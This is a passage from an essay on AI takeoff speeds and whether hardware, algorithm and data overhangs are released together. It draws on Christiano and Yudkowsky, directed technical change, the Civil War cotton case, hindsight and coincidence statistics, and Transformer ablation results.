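The arithmetic so far has allowed a whole stock to come into use at once. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect something more gradual. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as having succeeded Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in 2008, as the defender of gradual progress.

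Gradual progress could still be very fast. Christiano expected a slightly weaker AI to transform the world too, and to bring almost as much economic growth and military power as the stronger one. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He later put the chance of a sudden takeoff at about 30%.

In a 2019 online discussion, one participant applied the same reasoning to idle hardware. Before an AI reaches a high level by using the spare chips, another AI with slightly worse algorithms or data should use them to reach a slightly lower level. For example, suppose the spare chips provide a factor of 1,000 and a laboratory finds an algorithm that can use them. A competitor whose algorithm is a third as efficient could have used the same chips earlier. The laboratory would then surpass its competitor by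 a factor of 3, and the factor of 1,000 would already be part of the trend.

But a single competitor doesn't remove the jump, because its own system would have gained the factor of 1,000 all at once. The objection works only if there is a series of still weaker systems, which seems plausible where companies can profit from each small improvement. For instance, language model developers have bought more chips as their models became more useful.

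### Could an insight have no weaker version?

A reply in the same discussion was that the essential discovery may not come in degrees. A slightly earlier AI would either lack the discovery, and so be unable to exploit the spare chips, or have it, and so already have a large advantage over everything that came before. Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees supports this reply. Christiano gave the comparison some weight, but thought it neglected that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for ability in science or technology, whereas AI developers try to make every generation of systems useful.

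No single step in the measured history of image recognition is as large as the reply requires. In Hernandez and Brown's series, the efficiency gain over AlexNet rose to a factor of 4.3 in 2014, then to 11, 21, 25 and 44, the last in 2019. The first step was the largest, and it took more than two years. At today's pace, a 4.3-fold step would equal about half a year of progress.

But this series begins with a network that already worked, so it can't show how large the step to the first working network was. Hernandez and Brown thought that new capabilities probably accounted for more progress than the efficiency gains they could measure. They suggested that a simple game-playing system from 2013 might have needed at least 1,000 times as much computation to match the Go program AlphaGo. If some insights have no weaker version, their effects would appear in steps like this one, which the usual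 measurements leave out.

Some evidence also suggests that algorithmic progress is uneven. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 72% of the efficiency gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 compute levels, to the change from LSTMs to Transformers. They describe long periods of small refinements separated by rare changes of design. This weakens the case that methods improve smoothly. But the Transformer's advantage was much smaller at low compute, so developers obtained most of the gain over several years as they trained larger models.

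Even if an insight arrives all at once, it may take time to apply it to the whole stock of suitable chips. A discoverer who starts with a thousandth of those chips and doubles that share every month needs ten months to use them all. During those months, each new system is a stronger version of the one before. Progress would look smooth on a monthly chart, but nearly three years of ordinary progress would still happen in less than one. A discoverer who already owned a large data centre could go faster.

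The reply therefore holds only if a discovery brings a very large advantage at once and the discoverer can quickly apply it to most of the available chips. Few measured advances in algorithms meet these conditions, so a few years is a reasonable default estimate for releases that improve existing methods. The estimate is much less informative about an algorithm like the one Byrnes expects, because Davidson's framework assumes that developers could reach AGI by scaling up and improving current approaches, and that capability rises continuously with research effort. If current methods could never match the new algorithm, its gain could not be expressed as years of ordinary progress.

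## The view that hardware, algorithms and data bring one another about

The argument for a jump and the estimates in years of ordinary progress both assume that chips, methods and data grow separately. A third group of writers doubts this. If cheap chips lead researchers to look for methods that need many chips, and successful methods lead companies to collect data and buy more chips, several overhangs could be released close together without coincidence. Each overhang would also have little time to build up, because it would prompt people to invent ways to use it.

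### When plenty attracts invention, and when scarcity does

The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of inputs "is itself a spur to invention", and that inventors try to save on whichever input has become expensive. Hicks used this idea, which economists call induced innovation, to explain why European inventors had concentrated for centuries on saving labour. Capital had been growing faster than the workforce, which gave inventors a reason to use less labour.

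In Hicks's account, scarcity attracts invention. AI seems to show the opposite, since computation became cheaper and researchers developed methods that use more of it. Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, showed that both can happen. In his model, inventors design machines that work with only one of two inputs, such as skilled or unskilled labour. If conditions stay steady, a design for an input Z is worth:

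value of a design = β × (price of goods made with Z)^(1/β) × (quantity of Z) ÷ interest rate

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, describes how much of the output depends on the input itself and how much on the machines. The price term represents Hicks's effect, because a scarce input makes the goods produced with it expensive, which raises the reward for improving their production. The quantity term represents what Acemoglu calls the market size effect, because more people will want machines that work with an input if there is more of it.

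When an input becomes more plentiful, the market grows but the price falls. The stronger effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily users switch between the two inputs when relative prices change. If Z becomes k times as plentiful compared with the other input, and the existing machines stay the same, the model implies that the relative reward for inventing for Z changes by a factor of:

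k^(1 − 1/σ)

Suppose k is 4. If σ is 2, the reward doubles, so inventors turn towards the plentiful input. If σ is 1, nothing changes. If σ is one half, the reward falls to a quarter, and inventors turn towards the relatively scarce input. Invention therefore favours the abundant input if the two are substitutes and the scarce one if they are complements. Acemoglu (2002) developed this into a general framework in *Directed Technical Change*, and economists now use that title for the whole approach.

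The first application was to wages. *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* (Acemoglu, 1998) suggested that the rapid increase in American college graduates in the 1970s enlarged the market for technologies that skilled workers use. The additional graduates would lower the wage advantage of skilled workers at first, but the new technologies could later raise it above its original level. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* concludes that labour scarcity encourages technological advances if technology strongly saves labour, and discourages them if technology strongly complements labour.

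By the same reasoning, cheap chips could affect AI research in two ways. Where computation can replace another input, such as hand-written rules, cheaper chips should lead researchers to develop methods that use a lot of computation. Where computation and data are complements, cheaper chips should lead researchers to work on collecting data, generating it or using it better. In both cases, a change in the supply of one input leads to progress in another.

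### A test from the cotton trade

This is hard to test on AI because chips, methods and data have all improved together, and each might have caused the others. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, found a case where the supply of an input changed for reasons unrelated to invention. In 1860 British cotton mills got 77% of their raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. The American Civil War began the next year, and the Union Navy blockaded the Southern ports. India's share of British imports rose to 34% in 1861 and 74% in 1862.

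Indian cotton was difficult to use. Its small seeds clung to the fibres, it contained more dirt and leaves than American cotton, and American saw gins, which removed the seeds, tended to cut its fibres. The mills therefore needed better gins, better machines for opening compressed cotton, and carding machines that removed more dirt. Hanlon compared patents for these three kinds of machine with patents in 19 other categories of preparation and spinning technology. The three made up about 4–6% of the patents before the war. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back at 6% by 1867.

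In a regression that controlled for differences between categories and periods, the war roughly tripled patenting in these three categories compared with the rest. To check whether this was chance, Hanlon ran the same regression on all 1,540 possible sets of three categories, and almost none showed as large an increase. Patents that owners paid to renew also increased, so the rise wasn't limited to minor inventions.

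The new machines seem to have worked. Hanlon estimated that mills wasted about 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862, and between 15.5% and 17.9% by 1866–1868. Prices moved as the theory predicts for close substitutes. Indian cotton first became cheaper relative to American cotton, but from October 1862 its relative price recovered to the pre-war level, even though it was now much more plentiful. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their markets were too small to attract many inventors, and their relative prices stayed low.

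The speed of the response matters for overhangs, and in this case an abundant input attracted inventions within about three years. Inventors patented simple improvements in the first year of the war and more advanced machines later. Patents for removing dirt in carding rose first, partly because mills could modify machines they already owned. The manufacturer Dobson & Barlow took orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines. Patents for gins peaked only in 1863–1864, because they often involved entirely new machines and British firms had little experience of making gins.

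Hanlon acknowledged another possible explanation, that engineers improved the machines because they were now making and using more of them. One input would still have brought about progress in another, but without inventors deliberately following a market. The bigger difficulty in applying the case to AI is that mill engineers knew roughly what a better gin had to do, whereas an AI researcher may have plenty of chips and no idea what kind of algorithm would make good use of them.

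### When AI waited for machine power

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that computing power decided how fast AI could advance. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs tend to improve as fast as the machines available to researchers. His main evidence was that the power available to AI programs stalled for thirty years. According to *ROBOT* (Moravec, 1998), they ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) in both 1960 and 1990. Computers became far more efficient over that period, but funding fell and researchers spread it over many cheaper machines. After 1990 the power available to a program doubled every year, reaching several hundred MIPS by 1998. *Robot Predictions Evolution* adds that in the 1990s, as robots' computing power rose from 1 to 100 MIPS, they began to manage tasks such as driving long distances fast.

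Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned this reasoning by asking whether progress depended on the typical researcher's machine or on the fastest one available. If it was the typical machine, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. He also noted that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they thought the work needed too much computing power. Those researchers chose problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, where faster machines might not help.

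Moravec replied that other obstacles would appear in extreme cases, but that under the conditions of the time computing power was "the pacing factor for AI". In his simple model, a thousand researchers each have a workstation of 100 MIPS that costs as much per year as its user. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing power halves every year. The workstations must become a million times as powerful, which takes about twenty halvings, so human-level AI arrives in year 20. If the funder dismisses all but ten researchers and buys each a machine costing $10 million a year, the hardware is ready in year 14.

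But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson pointed out that if a large workforce had no drawbacks, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. That plan would deliberately create an enormous hardware overhang. It fails if researchers have to learn from each generation of machines before they can use the next, in which case algorithms and hardware will tend to advance together.

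The thirty-year pause also shows how this connection can fail. Fast computers existed, but most supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes, and Moravec said AI researchers had never had the money for one. Computer chess was the main exception. Its prestige attracted computer companies, and it kept advancing. The market size effect works only if people with access to the abundant input expect to gain from inventions that use it. In most of AI they didn't, so the hardware stock could grow for decades.

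### Why algorithms might follow the chips

In 2013, after a survey found that algorithms in several fields had improved about as fast as hardware, Hanson suggested that better hardware might be causing the improvement in algorithms, because cheaper machines let researchers try methods that had been too slow to be worth running. The computer scientist Sara Hooker described a stronger influence in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, arguing that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Neural networks, for example, did not succeed for decades, until researchers could use chips that do many simple calculations at once, which had been developed for video games.

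Hooker's argument implies that matching inputs arrive together partly because hardware determines which algorithms survive. Researchers drop ideas that run badly on existing chips, so the remaining methods fit those chips well. But some of the dropped ideas might do very well on different hardware, so an algorithm overhang could build up among them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of directed technical change to large language models. It starts from evidence that the most important algorithms of recent years are scale-dependent, meaning they help large training runs more than small ones. This may be simply because good algorithms need a lot of computation. Cunningham and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because laboratories were making their runs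 larger.

They imagine a world in which researchers know exactly which network designs would lead to superintelligence but lack the computation to use them well. They suggest that we don't live in that world, because without the computation nobody would have a reason to look for such designs or a way to check that they worked. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips might instead discover methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

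The two interpretations differ on what would happen if computation stopped growing. If good algorithms need ever larger runs, algorithmic progress will slow down too, but if researchers have been going where the funding is, they may turn to small-scale methods and keep making progress. In the second case, there could also be a stock of undiscovered methods of the kind Byrnes expects, which need few chips and which a laboratory with plenty of chips has less reason to look for. Historical data can't easily show which interpretation is right, because the largest runs have been growing throughout the period.

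Larger runs may also make good methods easier to recognise. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* contrasts two pictures of research. In one, researchers draw improvements from a fixed pool and can spot a good one equally easily in experiments of any size. In the other, scale-dependent improvements become easier to spot as training runs grow.

The Transformer illustrates the second picture. Suppose nobody had discovered it, and a researcher in 2026 tried a very poor version. At today's scale, that version might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, where a good one would be 1,000 times as efficient, but nobody could miss a 100-fold gain. If bad programming always removed nine-tenths of the gain, then at a small scale, where a method's true advantage was fivefold, the poor version would appear half as efficient as the old method, and the researcher would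 probably give up on it. At a scale where the true advantage was 50-fold, even the poor version would be five times as efficient as the old method.

This argument implies a limit on how long a scale-dependent method can stay unused, because larger training runs make the method both more valuable and easier to notice. Forethought concludes that a policy of expanding computation while holding back algorithms would probably be hard to maintain. *AI 2040*, a scenario, proposes such a policy, with training runs growing from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035 while algorithmic progress slows.

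The argument is weaker for methods that nobody has tried in any form, because a larger experiment makes a good idea easier to recognise but someone has to think of it first. The argument also may not apply equally to every kind of method. Forethought's author considers the evidence for scale dependence inconclusive for training after the main stage, such as rewarding a model for correct answers.

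Data can respond too. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, income from AI pays for chips and data collection, which make the next systems more capable. They also suggest that AI systems could help design practice tasks for training later ones. These links have become stronger as AI has earned more money. Earlier stocks of hardware and data, such as gaming chips and web pages, often grew for reasons unrelated to AI. In those years, hardware and data could shape algorithms, but AI had little effect on either.

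### Discoveries made more than once

If inventions follow from the inputs available, people with the same inputs should often make the same invention independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases in 1922, including the invention of calculus by Newton and Leibniz. They took this as evidence that inventions become almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern. He thought many discoveries look unique only because rivals stopped working on them after the first publication.

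The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that chance could produce much the same record. He found that a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent random events occur, fits the numbers of discoveries made by two people, three people and so on. If each possible discovery attracts an average of μ successful attempts in some period, the probability that exactly n people make it is:

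P(n) = e^(−μ) × μⁿ ÷ n!

Here n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and 0! equals 1. When μ is 1, the formula gives three times as many double discoveries as triple ones, and four times as many triple as quadruple. About 26% of possible discoveries have more than one discoverer, 37% have exactly one, and 37% have none. Researchers could therefore make many multiple discoveries and still miss a large share of what they could have found.

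But a good Poisson fit doesn't rule out induced innovation, because the average μ can depend on the supply of chips, the number of people looking and the money they expect to make. The price of hardware may determine how many researchers try, even if it is chance which of them succeeds and when.

Multiple discoveries are also weaker evidence about timing than they seem. If two people make the same invention in the same year, it was possible by then, but it may have been possible for decades, as the wheeled suitcase was. News of a discovery stops most people from making it again independently, so when historians record several independent discoveries of the same thing, the dates tend to be close together. And these records count several people finding one thing, while a combined release needs different things, such as a chip, a method and a dataset, to come into use together.

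### How large a stock each account leaves

The length of the wait connects these theories to the size of an overhang. Suppose that once a method becomes possible, researchers find it at an average rate of λ times a year. The probability that it's still undiscovered after t years is:

e^(−λ × t)

If discovery depends only on chance and λ is 0.1, the average wait is ten years, and the method has a 37% chance of staying undiscovered for at least that long. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a ten-year wait leaves a 32-fold hardware stock, as in the earlier delay calculation. If abundant chips attract enough researchers to raise λ to 1, the average wait falls to one year, and the chance of waiting at least three years is 5%. A one-year wait leaves a 1.4-fold hardware stock.

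These rates are invented. If hardware grows faster, even a short wait matters more. For example, if the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, waiting one year creates a fivefold hardware overhang. At the rate used earlier, where effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that equals about seven months of ordinary progress.

If advances in hardware, algorithms and data mostly bring one another about, new chips, methods and datasets should come into use within a few years of each other, but only a small unused stock of the other inputs will have built up when each arrives. Their combined release will look like a period of fast progress, with several groups working on similar methods. If chance dominates, some unused stocks will grow very large, but they will be released at largely unrelated times, so several large releases will rarely fall in the same year. Several large stocks can still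 be released together if the usual incentives fail for a long time and one discovery then makes all of them useful. Incentives can fail for that long, as shown by the decades when AI programs stayed at 1 MIPS while far faster machines did other work.

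## The view that convergence is a story told afterwards

Sceptics doubt the evidence that chips, methods and data sometimes come into use together, because the people who write histories of AI breakthroughs already know which projects succeeded. People who expect jumps, people who measure advances in years of ordinary progress and people who think the inputs cause one another all accept that this sometimes happens.

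### How knowing the outcome changes the evidence

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was. The classic experiments appear in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a psychology paper from 1975. Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He randomly divided the readers of each passage into five groups. One group didn't learn how the event ended. The other four each read a final sentence that stated a different outcome as fact, so three groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

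Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False reports had a similar effect. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who weren't told the outcome. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with 24 reported outcomes in all. Students rated every outcome likelier when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

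The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. In one version, students who believed the British had won gave 5.78 to the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. People who list the ingredients of an AI breakthrough are also judging which earlier facts mattered. A large dataset may seem decisive to someone who knows that a system trained on it succeeded, but unimportant to someone who thinks the system failed.

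Trying to ignore the outcome helped very little. Fischhoff asked a second group of students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and the reported outcomes still gained 9.2 points. A third group guessed how students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the gain was 8.7 points. He suggested that people who know an ending may reason backwards from it, much as someone who solves a maze from the exit can miss the wrong turns they would have met coming in.

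Later research mostly supports the effect but finds it fairly small. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Direct replications of Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) found an average effect of 0.60 with 890 participants. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all its comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications, lists one success and two failures. The two failures may come from the same data, since both also studied depressive symptoms and report their main result in almost the same words.

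Even in Fischhoff's original study, the distortion was moderate. On average, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Someone who would have given a breakthrough a 20% chance beforehand (odds of 1 to 4) would afterwards give it about 33% (odds of 1 to 2). The largest increase was 3.5-fold, which would turn a 2% chance into about 7%. Hindsight bias of this size can't make a very unlikely convergence look inevitable. But Fischhoff's students read one short passage, while an AI researcher may have heard the same success story many times. A dissertation titled *I knew it all along* also found that reading an article distorted by hindsight can increase the reader's own bias.

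Some of the change may also be justified. As Fischhoff noted, a judge who has seen several similar wars can reasonably learn from the result of another. When a network succeeds, people learn that its chips, method and data were sufficient, but they are mistaken if they conclude that anyone could have seen this in advance.

### Why successes alone can't show that convergence matters

A second problem is survivorship bias. Researchers study the ingredients of famous successes, but rarely those of failed projects. Suppose laboratories start 200 projects and ten succeed, eight after recent gains in hardware, algorithms and data and two without them. A historian who studies only the successes will report that 80% of breakthroughs followed a convergence. The table shows two invented situations in which that report would be correct.

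| | Projects with all three gains | Of these, successes | Projects without | Of these, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence makes no difference | 160 | 8 (5%) | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Convergence helps greatly | 40 | 8 (20%) | 160 | 2 (1.25%) |

In the first situation, most projects had all three gains, so most successes did too. In the second, a convergence made success 16 times as likely. The ten successes are identical in both, so the historian has to examine the 190 failures to tell which situation is real.

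### Projects that seemed to have what they needed

Japan's Fifth Generation project was a deliberate attempt to develop new hardware and software for AI together. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, reports that it ran from 1982 to 1992 under the trade ministry, cost 54.15 billion yen (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers. They used logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They also built special machines to run such programs. When the project began, the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro described its goal as integrated hardware and software for the major computer applications of the next decade, and he quoted that description in his later evaluation of the results (Shapiro, 1992).

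The project fell short of its goals. A New York Times story reproduced by San José State University describes it as "fizzling to a close", and its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, acknowledged criticism that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals". The project did produce technical advances. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) credited it with showing that logic could serve as a uniform framework for designing machines and software, and with enormous gains from running many operations at once.

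The three inputs probably weren't all present. The engineers had a method and built hardware for it as they went along, so they had no stock of idle machines to release. Their programs also needed knowledge written as explicit facts and rules, and no large archive of human knowledge existed in that form. The case is therefore good evidence that money and matching hardware aren't enough, but weak evidence about what happens when data is plentiful too.

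IBM's Watson looks closer to a full convergence. In 2011 it beat the best human players of *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz with indirect clues on almost any subject. Watson had powerful hardware and a method that worked on everyday language, and medicine had a huge store of journals and patient records. The day after the win, IBM advertised that it was exploring uses in health care, finance, law and academia. According to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* (Lohr, 2021), the company expected to transform industries and earn a fortune, but neither had happened ten years later.

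Watson's weak point was its method. Strickland (2019), in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, reports that Watson struggled to make sense of medical text in many of its attempted uses. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told her that AI systems of the time missed ambiguities and subtle clues that a doctor would notice. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that after nearly six years of development, the cancer version's treatment advice came entirely from human experts, who told it how to treat particular kinds of patient. The medical literature was a data overhang that Watson couldn't release. Language models have since become much better at reading such text.

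Forecasts about self-driving cars raise a different difficulty, because the verdict depends on how long one waits. In August 2016 Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in a commercial ride service by 2021. Fast graphics chips, neural networks that could recognise objects and plenty of recorded driving were all available. Ford missed its date, and Argo AI, the company it had backed to develop the software, closed in 2022. But Waymo, a sister company of Google, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. Recordings of ordinary driving may also have been the wrong data, because a safe car has to handle rare situations that such recordings seldom contain. Ford's forecast failed on its five-year schedule, but someone who allows ten years for a convergence to produce results might count the whole field as a slow success.

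An input was arguably missing in each of these cases, so they support the sceptics less than they seem to. But if we judge whether the inputs were ready by whether the project succeeded, no event could count against the claim that breakthroughs follow convergences. The judgement has to rest on evidence from before the outcome. Watson comes nearest to meeting this standard, because Lohr reports that the leading scientist behind it was already warning colleagues inside IBM while the company was making its promises.

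### Why one input always looks timely

Suppose a result needs a training method, a fast chip and a large dataset. The method appears in 1986, the chip in 2007 and the dataset in 2009, and a laboratory achieves the result in 2012. (These dates are invented.) The short gap between the dataset and the result is unsurprising, because nobody could have succeeded before 2009 and a laboratory that noticed the dataset would probably need only a few years to use it. The last input to arrive will appear shortly before the result, even if the others are decades old. The table compares this history with two others.

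| Method | Chip | Dataset | Result | Years from last input to result | Years from first input to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2007 | 2009 | 2012 | 3 | 23 |
| 1965 | 1986 | 2009 | 2012 | 3 | 44 |
| 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2012 | 3 | 2 |

Only the spread of the dates shows whether the inputs arrived together, because the wait after the last input is three years in every case. Only in the last row did three inputs arrive at nearly the same time. In the first row, the chip and the dataset arrived close together, but the method had already been available for more than twenty years.

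A wide spread is evidence against a coincidence, but it doesn't rule out a jump. Yudkowsky's argument about a missing piece predicts this pattern, because a late arrival gives the other stocks longer to grow. The last-arrival effect therefore undermines the claim that separate advances happened to coincide, but not the claim about accumulated stocks.

### Loose definitions and many chances

Whether three dates count as a convergence depends on how close together we require them to be. The statisticians Diaconis and Mosteller showed in *Methods for Studying Coincidences* (1989) that such choices matter a great deal. They attributed most coincidences without an obvious cause to four things: hidden causes, the way people notice and remember events, the habit of counting near matches as exact ones, and the large number of opportunities for something surprising to happen.

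Birthdays show the effect of near matches. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even. If birthdays on consecutive days also count, 14 people are enough. DasGupta (2005) gives an approximation from Diaconis and Mosteller for the number of people needed for an even chance:

number of people ≈ 1.2 × √(m ÷ (2k + 1))

Here m is the number of days in the year and k is the most days apart two birthdays can be and still count as a match. With m at 365, the formula gives about 23 people when k is 0 and about 13 when k is 1, close to the exact answers. *Birthday Surprises* (2005) adds that among four people, there is a 70% chance that two have birthdays within 30 days of each other.

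The same thing happens with the dates of inventions. Suppose that three inputs each become available at a random time in a thirty-year period, independently of one another. If w is the allowed gap divided by the length of the period, the chance that at least two of them fall within the gap is 1 − (1 − 2w)³, and the chance that all three do is 3w² − 2w³. This gives:

| What counts as a convergence | Within two years | Within five years |
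|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three inputs | 35% | 70% |
| All three inputs | 1.3% | 7.4% |

A writer will usually find a convergence if any two of the three inputs arriving within five years count as one, but will rarely find one by chance if all three must arrive within two years. The writer can also choose which date to use for each input. For example, a method might be first published in 1986 and first released as free software in 2008. If the chip dates from 2007 and the dataset from 2009, using the software date shrinks the spread from 23 years to 2.

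Diaconis and Mosteller's last principle is the law of truly large numbers. In an example that Carrier, a historian, quotes on his blog, something that happens to one person in a million each day would happen about 250 times a day in a country of 250 million. AI offers fewer opportunities for coincidence, but a match somewhere can still be likely. If historians examined twenty separate tasks, such as speech recognition and translation, and each had a 7.4% chance of a three-way match within five years, the chance of at least one match would be 79%. The historians would probably write about the task that matched.

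These calculations assume that the dates are independent. If cheap chips lead people to find methods and collect data, as the induced-innovation writers argue, real matches should be more common than in the table. Cheap chips would then be a hidden cause, the first explanation on Diaconis and Mosteller's list. To detect it, a historian needs to find more matches than chance would produce under the same definition of a match.

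### What selection leaves unexplained

People who take convergence seriously can accept all of this and still reply that selection explains why we notice coincidences but explains little about how much is gained when one occurs. Diaconis and Mosteller discussed a woman who won a lottery twice, which newspapers reported as a 1 in 17 trillion chance. She still received both prizes, even though it isn't very surprising that somebody wins twice when millions of people buy tickets.

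Researchers can also measure the size of the gain without relying on history, by finding the interaction ratio in new experiments. The ratio doesn't depend on how often such combinations occur, and knowing that a combination became famous can't change the error rate of a network trained today.

Selection can still distort such measurements in two ways. Researchers are more likely to test combinations they already know worked, so the average ratio in published experiments may be higher than the average for all possible combinations. And if they measure many gains with some random error, the largest is probably an overestimate, because its error is more likely to be positive. Both problems are smaller when researchers choose the combinations beforehand and report all the results.

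The reply therefore defends the claim that some inputs strengthen one another, but a few famous cases still don't show that large convergences are common or that another one is due. Showing either would require counting the failures and near misses as well.

### How to test for convergence fairly

A fair historical test would make most of its choices before anyone looks at the results:

1. **Choose the inputs in advance.** Specify what counts as enough hardware, a suitable method and a sufficient dataset for the task, preferably using requirements that researchers wrote down before the result.
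2. **Fix two time limits.** One is the largest spread of dates that counts as a convergence, such as five years for all three inputs. The other is how long to wait for a result before recording a failure.
3. **Date every input by first availability.** Use the first year in which a well-funded laboratory could have obtained it, and apply the same rule to all three. Record the year of first serious use separately, since the gap between the two shows how long the overhang lasted.
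4. **Judge readiness without using the outcome.** Fischhoff's students couldn't ignore an outcome when he asked them to, so the judges should work from documents of the time or not know how the project ended.
5. **Include every case that fits.** Count convergences that led to nothing and breakthroughs that happened without one, as well as the famous successes.
6. **Compare both frequency and size.** Check whether convergences are more common than independent dates would produce, and whether the gains that follow them are larger than the gains that follow single advances.

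## Experiments that combine hardware, algorithm and data gains

To find the interaction ratio of two improvements, a researcher needs four results: one with neither improvement, one with each alone, and one with both. Studies of AI progress rarely have all four. Most either measure each improvement separately and multiply the gains, which assumes that they multiply, or measure only the total gain. But some experiments with small language models, logic solvers and chess programs have enough of the four results to check whether the gains multiply.

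### Four changes to a small Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues tested changes in method. They trained a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters with current design choices, replaced one choice at a time with an alternative, and measured each choice's compute-equivalent gain at a fixed level of error. Four of the changes separate current Transformers from those of 2017:

| Newer choice | What it affects | Gain in training efficiency |
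|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | How each unit in the network shapes its output | 1.17 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the network represents word order | 1.44 |
| Earlier and simpler normalization | How the network keeps its numbers in a stable range | 1.87 for the earlier position, 1.09 for the simpler form |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | How quickly the training steps shrink | Under 1.05 |

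If these gains multiplied, the current design would be 3.55 times as efficient as the old one. Gundlach and colleagues then trained a "Retro" Transformer with all four older choices, and the current design was only 1.33 times as efficient. The measured gain was therefore about 0.37 times the predicted one (1.33 ÷ 3.55).

In a similar comparison with the LSTM, the factor predicted from the separate gains was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9, a ratio of 0.36. This is hardly independent evidence, because both figures include a gain of about 6 for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, which cancels out in the ratio. The whole shortfall therefore comes from the same four changes.

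Its size is also uncertain. The factor of 1.33 comes from curves that the researchers fitted to models of many sizes. When they compared individual training runs instead, the current design was 2.7 times as efficient as the Retro one, which would put the ratio at 0.76. Both ratios are below 1, but a forecaster who multiplied the separate gains would be wrong by a factor of 2.7 based on the fitted curves and only 1.3 based on the individual runs.

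These networks were tiny. At the target error of 5.3, a model is about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely options. A Transformer can reach that level with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, some 20 billion times less than the estimate for GPT-4. The researchers also started with only three learning rates for each altered network, and better tuning could easily change a gain as small as 17%.

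### A Model T engine in a modern car

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with an analogy. If an engineer put a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, the old engine might run far worse than it did in the Model T, because nothing around it would fit. An engineer who judged every modern part by swapping in its old counterpart would overestimate how much each one had contributed.

A ratio of 0.37 has a different meaning in this analogy because the interaction ratio uses the gain from each improvement alone, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much efficiency a network lost when they removed one improvement and kept the rest.

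In an invented example, either of two new parts alone doubles an old system's efficiency, and both together raise it eightfold. The combined gain divided by the product of the separate gains is 8 ÷ (2 × 2), or 2, so the parts are complements. Removing either part from the finished system cuts its efficiency from 8 to 2, a factor of 4. Calculating the ratio from these losses instead gives 8 ÷ (4 × 4), or 0.5, for the same parts.

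The two ratios are always reciprocals when there are two parts, but not necessarily when there are four, so nobody can convert the 0.37 into an interaction ratio without more runs. The 0.37 also doesn't prove that the four changes are substitutes. If the Model T explanation is right, each new part works best with the other new parts, and the changes are complements. Training four more networks, each adding one change to the Retro Transformer, would give the interaction ratio directly. Testing every combination would take 16 networks in all.

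Gundlach and colleagues also give an example of a method whose value depends on the model's architecture. Adam, a training procedure that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, makes Transformers more efficient, but most of the best LSTMs used simpler procedures.

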